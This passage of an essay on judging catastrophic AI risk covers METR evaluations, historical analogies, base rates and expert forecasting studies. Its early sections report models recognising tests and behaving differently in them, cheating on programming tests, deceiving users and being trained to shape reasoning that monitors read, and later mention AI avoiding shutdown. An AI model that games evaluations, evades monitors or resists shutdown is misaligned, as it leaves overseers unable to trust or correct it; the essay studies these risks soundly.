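For gradual correction to work, then, the dangerous faults must appear in weaker models, developers must notice them, and the repairs must remove the faults themselves and not just their visible signs. The first condition holds for some faults, since current models sometimes cheat, deceive users or get around restrictions, and developers know about many of these cases. The second condition is more worrying. METR's notes describe a November 2026 study of 19 tests of alignment (whether a model has the aims its developers intended) and 36 tests of capability. It found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so good results become less informative as models improve.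 On the third condition, the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5 shows that companies can fix faults that users see and complain about, but faults that nobody sees don't get fixed this way.

### Safe because it is weak

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, from October 2026, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July that year. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mostly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or training meant to give them good aims. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

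The reason a model's risk is low matters as much as the size of the risk. For example, two models could pose the same low risk today, and each could have a successor that inherits its aims and has a 90% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe.

| | Chance that it could cause a catastrophe | Chance that it would, if it could | Risk now | Successor's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 30% | 0.3% | 27% |
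| Model B | 60% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.45% |

A year without disasters would look the same for both models. METR's review suggests that Anthropic's models in July 2026 were more like model A than model B, in that they avoided disaster mainly because they were weak. The review doesn't show that their aims were bad. The 30% is invented, and the true figure could be far lower. But the review does show that the absence of catastrophes so far gives little information about that column, which is the one that will matter later.

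Some of the reassuring evidence about monitoring has the same weakness. In August 2025, METR found that models from three companies struggled to evade AI systems that read their written reasoning for signs of trouble. That was good news, but it depended on a limit in the models' abilities. In April 2026, METR reported that a small amount of extra training roughly tripled four models' ability to follow instructions about how to write that reasoning, from an average of 2.9% to a still poor 8.8%, on tasks unlike those they had trained on.

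Developers can strengthen the inference by stating what it depends on, as METR did for one of its own monitors, which blocks an AI's actions one at a time. METR listed the claims that must be true for the monitor to work, the evidence for each, and the remaining gaps. Anyone who does this for a safety method can mark the claims that hold only because the model is weak and retest them with every new model. These tests go out of date sooner when progress is faster. METR's two reports on Anthropic, published about two weeks apart, found that the company's models were safe mainly because of their limits, and that they were losing those limits about twice as fast as before.

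## Analogies, model uncertainty and expert judgement

Loss curves and tests on weaker models are at least observations of AI. But nobody has a close case to observe for some of the most important questions, such as what would happen if a system could outplan every government. People instead use analogies, general arguments and the judgement of experts, who rely on the same analogies and arguments.

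### When an analogy works

In an argument by analogy, two things share a feature, and because the feature led to some result in the first, we infer that it will probably lead to the same result in the second. The inference depends on whether the shared feature produces the result. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes, and that shape helps a shark swim fast, so a dolphin is probably fast too. Inferring that dolphins breathe water would be a mistake, because the shape doesn't give an animal gills.

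The best-known analogy for superintelligence compares people with other apes. Nielsen (2025) summarises it in *ASI existential risk* as the argument that chimpanzees ought to be wary of people, so people ought to be wary of creating more capable successors. Both cases involve a large advantage in planning, making tools and working together. People's advantage gave them control over where chimpanzees can live, and much of the harm to chimpanzees comes from people clearing forests for unrelated reasons.

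The analogy may fail because chimpanzees did not build us. They had no influence over what we want, could not test early versions of us and could not decide against making the next one. The comparison therefore gives some support to the premise that a far more capable system would win a conflict, but very little to the premise that its aims would conflict with ours.

### Past technologies

People who expect AI to be manageable usually compare it with earlier technologies, where problems showed up while they were still small and people responded. Nielsen is worried about superintelligence, but he grants that for each case like asbestos or leaded petrol, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. Sometimes people act before any harm occurs. Scientists who had been working towards "mirror bacteria" abandoned the work and published a warning.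 The molecules of these bacteria would be mirror images of the normal ones, and the bacteria might escape immune defences.

This analogy could fail because an AI with bad aims might try to stop people from removing it, which asbestos could not do. It could also fail if capabilities grow quickly, since, as Nielsen points out, dealing with problems as they arise works only if institutions have time to adapt. The record is also biased, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to add it.

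Nielsen worries mainly about people misusing AI, a danger that doesn't depend on AI having aims of its own. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about the apocalypse. According to a historian Nielsen cites, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people, but the cult's attacks killed only dozens. An obedient superintelligence could give such groups the competence they have mostly lacked.

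Experts can also choose the wrong precedent. Admiral William Leahy told President Truman that the atomic bomb "will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives". The explosives he knew released chemical energy, but the bomb released nuclear energy. His mistake doesn't show that past technologies are a bad guide to AI. That requires identifying a relevant difference between them and AI, as any physicist on the bomb project could have done for Leahy's comparison.

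### Conquerors, bodyguards and poisoned milk

People who worry about superintelligence have also collected historical precedents for thirteen ways it could go wrong. The precedents vary a lot in quality.

Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire with a small expeditionary force. The parallel with AI is supposed to be a strategic advantage that makes up for small numbers. The Spaniards were not more intelligent than the Aztecs, but they had steel weapons, horses and many local allies, and they carried diseases to which the Aztecs had no immunity. The conquest shows that a small force can bring down a large state by exploiting its divisions, which an AI might also do, but it provides little evidence about whether intelligence alone would be enough.

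The Janissaries are a closer match. Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian families and raised them in barracks to be loyal only to the court. Later Janissaries killed a reforming sultan and blocked military reforms, until another sultan destroyed the corps in 1826. In both cases, people depend on a force they cannot easily overpower, after trying to shape its loyalties from the start. But the Janissaries acquired wealth and ties in the city, and so had human interests to defend, while an AI might never acquire anything comparable. An optimist could also reasonably point out that the training worked for generations.

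The third precedent is about measurement. Chinese buyers tested milk powder for nitrogen as a stand-in for protein, so suppliers added melamine, a harmful chemical that is rich in nitrogen. Suppliers and AI systems both face strong pressure to do well on a measure that only approximates what people want. This pressure doesn't depend on the suppliers being human, and current models already cheat on programming tests in much the same way. This inference has the best support of the three. But the authorities could uncover the fraud and punish the suppliers, and the precedent gives no evidence about whether people could do the same with a superintelligence.

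A list of disasters also can't show how often disasters happen. Many hired guards stayed loyal, including the Swiss Guard, which has protected popes since 1506. Twenty coups among 40 such forces would be much more alarming than twenty among 2,000.

### The complaint that "AI is different"

Some critics complain that people who believe superintelligence is dangerous use precedents selectively. When someone points out that rulers controlled coerced populations for millennia, believers answer that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any human population. When someone points out that AI companies still need programmers and more computing power, they answer that a smarter system would find a way around such constraints. Yet they still cite Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs and human dominance over chimpanzees as warnings. If they reject every reassuring precedent because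 "AI is different" but don't apply that objection to the alarming ones, no historical evidence could count against their conclusion.

This complaint is fair when made against anyone who thinks it is enough to point to a difference. AI differs from everything else in some respect, so a difference weakens an analogy only if it affects the feature the inference relies on. AI's greater capability does weaken the analogy with coerced populations, because rulers controlled them by being stronger and better organised. But anyone who also says that AI is too alien for human precedents would, to be consistent, also have to reject the precedent of Cortés, who wanted gold and land. Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse if they treat the slow spread of electricity as a guide to AI but dismiss what people did to other species as a mere metaphor.

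Sometimes the difference is decisive. Electricity, television and the internet did not automate all intellectual work, but nobody built them to do that, whereas several companies are trying to build AI that will. The history of those technologies is therefore weak evidence about whether AI can do it, though it may be a good guide to how quickly businesses would adopt such a system.

### Options that people could not think of

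In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer explains why one part of the argument has to rely on analogy. A superintelligence would probably have options that no human could think of. But any example a human author gives is something a human could think of, so nobody can illustrate the claim directly.

He therefore uses a series of imaginary memoirs to explore what would happen if ants could make humans serve them. In the first, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, as the ants would want. They never study disease, so they can do nothing when an epidemic destroys the colonies. In the second, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms to kill them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards. In a later memoir, humans may take only actions that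 ants can recognise. This restriction is meant to rule out schemes like the farms, but it also rules out developing a drug against a deadly fungus.

This inference depends on a gap in concepts, because ants have no idea of a farm or a drug. Conitzer acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect in another way, since ants and people both evolved, whereas people would create the AI. He doesn't think this matters for his purpose, which is to imagine what success would look like. A more serious difference is that people have language and science and can learn new concepts, as grandmasters did from AlphaZero's chess. Conitzer also suspects that many people who work on controlling superintelligence imagine a smaller gap between it and us than between us and ants.

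His argument also implies that a lack of examples isn't evidence for or against options beyond human imagination, because nobody could give examples whether or not such options exist. There is some indirect evidence from history. Nobody in 1700 could have listed a nuclear bomb among the possible weapons, so people at any given time do overlook important options. But people eventually thought of the bomb, so this example doesn't show whether there are options they would never think of.

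### Three base rates for one event

A forecaster who distrusts individual analogies can count past cases instead. The set of cases is called a reference class, and the share of them that ended a certain way is its base rate. For human extinction caused by a superintelligence, at least three classes seem natural. The table uses invented round numbers and a standard rule for small samples,

base rate = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2),

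where *n* is the number of cases and *k* is the number that ended in extinction. The rule avoids the conclusion that anything that hasn't happened yet is impossible.

| Reference class | Cases | Ended in extinction | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Predictions of doom | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Large animals faced with the arrival of a more capable species | 100 | 70 | 70% |

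Real forecasters use such different classes. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues studied a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics. The worried group pointed out that large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. Sceptics mentioned earlier fears about technology, such as the "millennium bug" that some people expected to crash the world's computers in 2000.

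Each base rate depends on which cases one includes. The third class would have a far lower rate if it covered every species, including insects and weeds. If the first class covered only technologies that might plausibly kill everyone, it would have perhaps two members, nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and the rule would give 25%. That figure mostly reflects how little one can learn from two cases. The millennium bug is an ambiguous member of the second class, because programmers spent years fixing the fault before 2000.

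Averaging doesn't remove the problem. With weights of 80% on technologies and 10% on each of the others, the answer is about 7%, nearly all of it from the animals. Getting an answer below 1% requires giving the animals a weight of hardly more than 1%.

Experts also divide their probabilities among several analogies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports experts' estimates of how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. On average, they gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to the effect of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture and 11% to that of the rise of humans. These figures show that experts don't agree on a single comparison, though they describe only the size of the change, not whether it would be harmful.

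### The chance that the argument is wrong

An expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

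where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The reader's overall estimate is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme case, in which a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, a figure whose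 exact value hardly matters because the chance of a mistake in the physics is so much larger.

The formula works in both directions. Take an argument that the risk from superintelligence is 90%, and suppose that a reader gives the argument a 30% chance of being sound and would put the risk at 2% otherwise:

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.284, or about 28%.

Now take an argument that the risk is practically zero. If it has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 5% if it is, the total is at least

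0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 0.05%.

Doubt pulls the first estimate down by more than two-thirds and pushes the second up from almost nothing.

Ord and colleagues suggest judging how far to trust an argument by separating its background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. For example, the theory might be that agents who are good at reaching goals tend to gather resources, and the model might be that today's training methods will produce such agents. Someone who is 80% sure of the theory, 50% sure of the model given the theory, and 75% sure of the remaining steps should be 30% sure of the whole argument (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75).

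Refuting an argument for danger doesn't show that there is no danger. People who find a flaw in an argument tend to forget the last part of the formula, which is the risk if the argument fails. If the reader in the first example put that risk at 20% instead of 2%, the total would be 41%. If they had no idea what it was, they could say only that the total lies between 27% and 97%.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours reporting this kind of range because uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. If one side of a die certainly has a star and three others might, the probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. CSET calls the lower figure "belief" and the upper figure "plausibility". A wide range is more honest than a single invented number, but a government still has to decide what to do. *Big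 Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people can't avoid using rough and contested probabilities when doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned NASA before the *Challenger* disaster also had no large statistical trials to rely on.

A second argument can reduce the doubt if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments for safety each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If the risk in that case is 5%, the total risk is 0.0005%. But if both arguments assume that people could always switch the system off, they may well both be flawed for the same reason, and the second adds little.

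### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether discussion brings well-informed people closer together. They chose 22 participants who disagreed. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The worried group were experts recommended by people at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and in the effective altruism movement. Because the participants were selected in this way, we can't infer from the results what experts in general believe.

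Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
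|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small movement was only partly due to the discussions. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to how seriously governments and the public were taking AI after GPT-4's release. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose.

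Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates. The best one for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. A typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and 22.9%. A yes would raise Yael's estimate to 30.5% and barely move Blake's, widening their disagreement, while a no would lower Yael's to 19.4%. Both thought no was more likely, so on average they could expect the answer to narrow the gap by about 5%.

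Other questions would help even less. Ten participants thought economic growth above 15% in a single year would be a sign of greater risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that only dangerously powerful AI could produce such growth, while others thought the AI would have to be well controlled to do so.

### Why so little changed

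Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments. Part of the explanation is that a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, since a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. Someone with a very low estimate should therefore expect it to change little. They may still change their mind dramatically if something unlikely happens. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% if METR had found the dangerous abilities.

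The two groups also started from opposite defaults. Sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the worried group thought that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose there are five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, so that all five happen about 3% of the time. If extinction requires all five, the risk is about 3%, but if survival requires all five, the risk is about 97%. Multiplying the probabilities correctly doesn't show which assumption is right.

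The two groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The worried group doubted that base rates could apply to something so new. Each group would have taken it as important evidence if its own kind of expert had changed their minds, but not if the other group's experts had.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes, including extinction and the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years,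 and the sceptics gave 30%.

The sceptics' low numbers for this century leave very little room for error. Suppose that a sceptic who ends at 0.12% would put the risk at 20% if their reasoning were unsound. By the formula above, they can allow at most a 0.6% chance that it is unsound, which is a lot of confidence in a forecast about the next 77 years. A sceptic who would put the risk at only 1% in that case could allow a 12% chance of error. The worried group's numbers were not reliable either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked what it would mean if AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the typical worried participant treated this as a grave sign after ten minutes' thought. After an hour's thought, the median answer was that it would *lower* the risk of existential catastrophe.

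Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What later forecasts add

All the sceptics had taken part in a larger tournament in 2022, and some of its questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that everyone underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across four AI tests, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and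 experts gave 24.6%.

This counts against the sceptics' view that powerful AI would be slow to arrive, but it is weaker evidence about whether such AI would be dangerous. Across all 38 settled questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change. Participants' accuracy also did not correlate significantly with their estimates of long-term risk, so their records so far can't show whose estimates to trust.

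Superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI more than experts have. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, their median date for AGI was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. That survey's experts were a broad panel, not the worried group from 2023, so this doesn't show that the two sides of the earlier study have converged.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked the same panel about a less extreme catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gives this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. The survey closed in June 2026, before most of that year's AI solutions to famous mathematical problems. Those results make the rapid scenario more likely, but in that scenario AI also matches the best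 people at physical tasks by 2030, and skill at proving theorems is poor evidence that it will.
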